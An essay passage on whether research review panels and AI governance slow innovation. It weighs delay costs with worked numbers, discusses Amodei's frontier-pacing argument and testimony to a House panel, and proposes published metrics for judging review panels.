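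Most of these people have something to gain from their position. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which would benefit a company near the front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

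Amodei suggests a good test for any delay, which is to ask what people would do with the extra time. He thinks they could have done little in 2023, because the models were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers, but that safety researchers can learn so much from today's models that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The same test applies to a review panel. A three-week delay may be worthwhile if an expert spends it trying to break the system, but it adds nothing if the project is only waiting in a queue.

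A low-risk medical tool usually fails this test. Suppose a tool that helps doctors read scans would save 120 lives a year, so that a month's delay costs 10. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost 100 lives, and that a review would catch 40% of such faults. On average, the review saves

0.05 × 100 × 0.4 = 2 lives.

A review that delays the tool by a month therefore causes five times as many deaths as it prevents. If the hospital runs the review while it negotiates the contract, the review still prevents two deaths and causes none. If the chance of a fault were 30%, the review would prevent 12 deaths, and even a month's delay would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about ethics can disagree about a particular delay.

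| Project | What a month's delay loses | What the month could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Theory paper with no dangerous use | A little knowledge, a month later | Almost nothing |
| Low-risk medical tool | Treatment for patients who need it now | Usually little, if the hospital tests the tool anyway |
| AI tutor | A month of better lessons | A test on struggling students |
| Frontier model | Commercial advantage, and perhaps earlier scientific advances | Time to study and control a system that could do great harm |

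Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so Amodei knows from experience the harm that delay can do. Slowing frontier AI development while speeding up medical tools is consistent, but the two aims can conflict because some future treatments may depend on more powerful models. Patients who need those treatments would then wait longer for them.

Some people deny that governance slows innovation. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) reports testimony by Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. Vogel asked for governance throughout an AI system's life and cited simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents turned into crises.

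Simulations like these may be a reason to govern AI agents, but they don't measure how fast anyone innovates. The word "effective" also makes the claim hard to disprove, because a supporter can say that any governance that slowed a project wasn't effective. A proper test would compare how long similar projects take with and without a review. The evidence so far suggests the claim is true of projects whose review can run alongside something slower, such as a contract negotiation, and false of very short projects.

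### Signs that an outsider can check

An outsider can't easily measure how much harm a review prevents, but a panel could publish eight simpler figures every year.

| Sign | Worrying result | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Median turnaround time | Several weeks for a light review | The panel has too few people or meets too rarely. |
| Slowest turnaround time | Many times the median | Difficult cases get stuck, and nobody has to settle them. |
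| Share of low-risk projects in full review | More than a few per cent | Triage sends projects to the full panel out of caution. |
| Agreement between two panels on the same proposal | Little better than chance | The decision depends on who happens to read the proposal. |
| Design changes per iteration | Close to zero | The extra rounds produce paperwork. |
| Withdrawals | More than in similar programmes without a review | The review drives projects away. |
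| Appeals upheld | Most of them, or none in many years | The panel often misjudges projects, or the appeal isn't independent. |
| Mitigation commitments kept | Few, or nobody has checked | The approval is mostly for show. |

Some of these figures need care. Two panels will often agree by luck. If each asks 39% of teams for a response, as Stanford's did in its first year, and picks them at random, the panels will agree on

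0.39² + 0.61² ≈ 52%

of proposals. An agreement rate of 76% would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Two panels that approve everything will agree every time, so outsiders should look at the approval rate too.

A panel may also call a project high-risk to justify a full review. To check for this, an independent person could sort a sample of projects by risk without seeing the panel's classifications.

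The count of design changes should exclude wording corrections. If 12 iterations lead to three design changes, the rate is 0.25 per iteration, which could be acceptable if most of the plans were already good. A panel that found no changes worth making in 50 iterations should probably stop asking for iterations.

A count of withdrawals leaves out teams that never applied. Some teams also withdraw because they find a better grant or realise their idea is dangerous, so the funder should ask each team why it left. A low number of appeals is hard to interpret, because teams may be satisfied or may be afraid of annoying the people who will judge their next proposal.

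It helps to read the figures together. A panel that is slow, gives many low-risk projects a full review and rarely changes a design is acting as a gatekeeper. A panel that answers within days but changes nothing and never checks whether teams keep their commitments probably exists for appearances. A panel that is slow but often gets real changes that teams carry out is a safeguard that needs more staff.

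Panels will also learn to make their figures look better. A panel can shorten its reported turnaround time by sending the team a question just before the deadline and stopping the clock until the team answers. Also publishing the total time from submission to decision would expose this.
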